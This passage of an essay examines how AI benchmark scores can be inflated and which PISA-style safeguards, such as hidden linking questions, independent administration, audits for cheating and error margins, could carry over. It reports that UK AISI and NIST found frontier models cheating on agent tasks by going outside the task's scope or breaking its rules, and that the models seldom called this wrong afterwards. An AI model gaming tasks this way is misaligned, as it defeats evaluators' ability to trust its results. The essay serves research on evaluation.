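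Selection may have a larger effect when the test is whether a conference will accept a paper written by AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰).

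There are signs that measured skills have grown faster than unmeasured ones. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on tasks with easily verifiable results and a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. It cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote, that gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

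This is good evidence that a gap existed in mid-2026, but two papers at one point in time cannot show that it is growing. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with a different model and supporting software had similar problems, so the failures were probably not due to one poor set-up.

Even if the gap is growing, rankings may not be the cause. Developers can train a model more effectively when a computer can check its answers, so they would presumably train on such tasks even without a leaderboard. Open-ended research may also just be harder. The agents in the study gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent, which looks more like poor judgement than the result of training for tests. The standards also differ, because a programming test requires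 only a working program, while a leading conference also expects a paper to be interesting.

Open problems in mathematics help separate these explanations. Few of them belonged to a benchmark, yet AI systems solved dozens in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. Skills that are easy to check but mostly unranked have therefore improved very quickly, so ease of checking explains the pattern better than rankings do. To test whether rankings also have an effect, researchers could compare progress on two skills that are equally easy to check, only one of which is ranked.

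SWE-bench Verified was a revised version of an older benchmark, and OpenAI stopped using it after 18 months. That fits the prediction about replacing questions, but it is only one case. Benchmarks can also stop being informative without any teaching to the test, because scores bunch together near the top once models really can do almost all the tasks.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, warn that a benchmark may come to measure how familiar a model is with the benchmark's structure. They recommend tests that a program generates and adapts to the model. Models could not then memorise particular questions, but developers could still generate similar ones for training. Keeping questions secret may also help a test stay informative. PISA has reused secret questions from round to round with no clear sign of widespread score inflation. The prediction that benchmark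 scores will become inflated may therefore hold only for questions that developers can see or closely imitate.

### Which safeguards transfer, and what they cost

PISA's safeguards depend on a definition of what the test measures, because without one nobody can choose an audit test or decide whether a gain is real. The OECD publishes such a definition for each subject. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of the ability they tested or none at all. Writing a definition costs little money, but it may force a benchmark's makers to claim less.

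Secret linking questions transfer well. An operator could keep one set of questions hidden for years, give it to each new model and compare the results with public scores. The main cost is the number of questions. If a model scores about 80%, detecting a three-point gap between the public and hidden sets requires this many questions in each:

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 1,370

Writing hidden questions is affordable for school mathematics, but it may not be for research-level problems, since FrontierMath needed more than 60 mathematicians to produce a few hundred. Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, so flaws like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could go unnoticed for years. An independent reviewer could inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, but this would risk another leak.

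Independent administration would stop developers from choosing their own settings and reporting only the results they like. Gray Swan already works much like this, writing its own tests, running new models on them and publishing every result. But it is a single company doing all the jobs that PISA divides among several bodies. An outside operator needs access to the model, ideally before its release, and money for the computation. If the money comes from developers, a pooled fund would give each of them less influence than OpenAI had over FrontierMath. Standard settings may also understate what a model can do with software designed for it.

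Adjudication, the review that decides whether a country's data are good enough to publish, is comparable to inspecting AI agents' records for cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says a model cheats when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another AI model to search the records, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the search can miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its own search found. Questioning the models cannot replace this inspection. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models, when questioned afterwards, called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

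Carefully reviewing the 1,518 runs in Kouremetis's study would take one person about 250 hours, at ten minutes per run. Reviewers can also reach very different totals. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful runs. These figures are not directly comparable, because NIST counted all runs, Kouremetis counted only successful ones, and the models differed. Leaderboards would therefore need a shared definition of cheating before they could disqualify results fairly. They would also need the power to exclude results, as the OECD can exclude a country's data.

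Published error margins are the easiest safeguard to copy. A leaderboard could give a range of ranks for each model and show models as tied when their scores are too close to separate. For a simple set of questions, this takes only a short calculation. An agent's results can vary between attempts, so the operator should also repeat each task. Gray Swan runs each task five times, which takes five times as much computation and would be very expensive if each attempt took hours. The margin would not account for bias from contamination, selection or cheating, so publishing it without the other safeguards could make an inflated score look more trustworthy.
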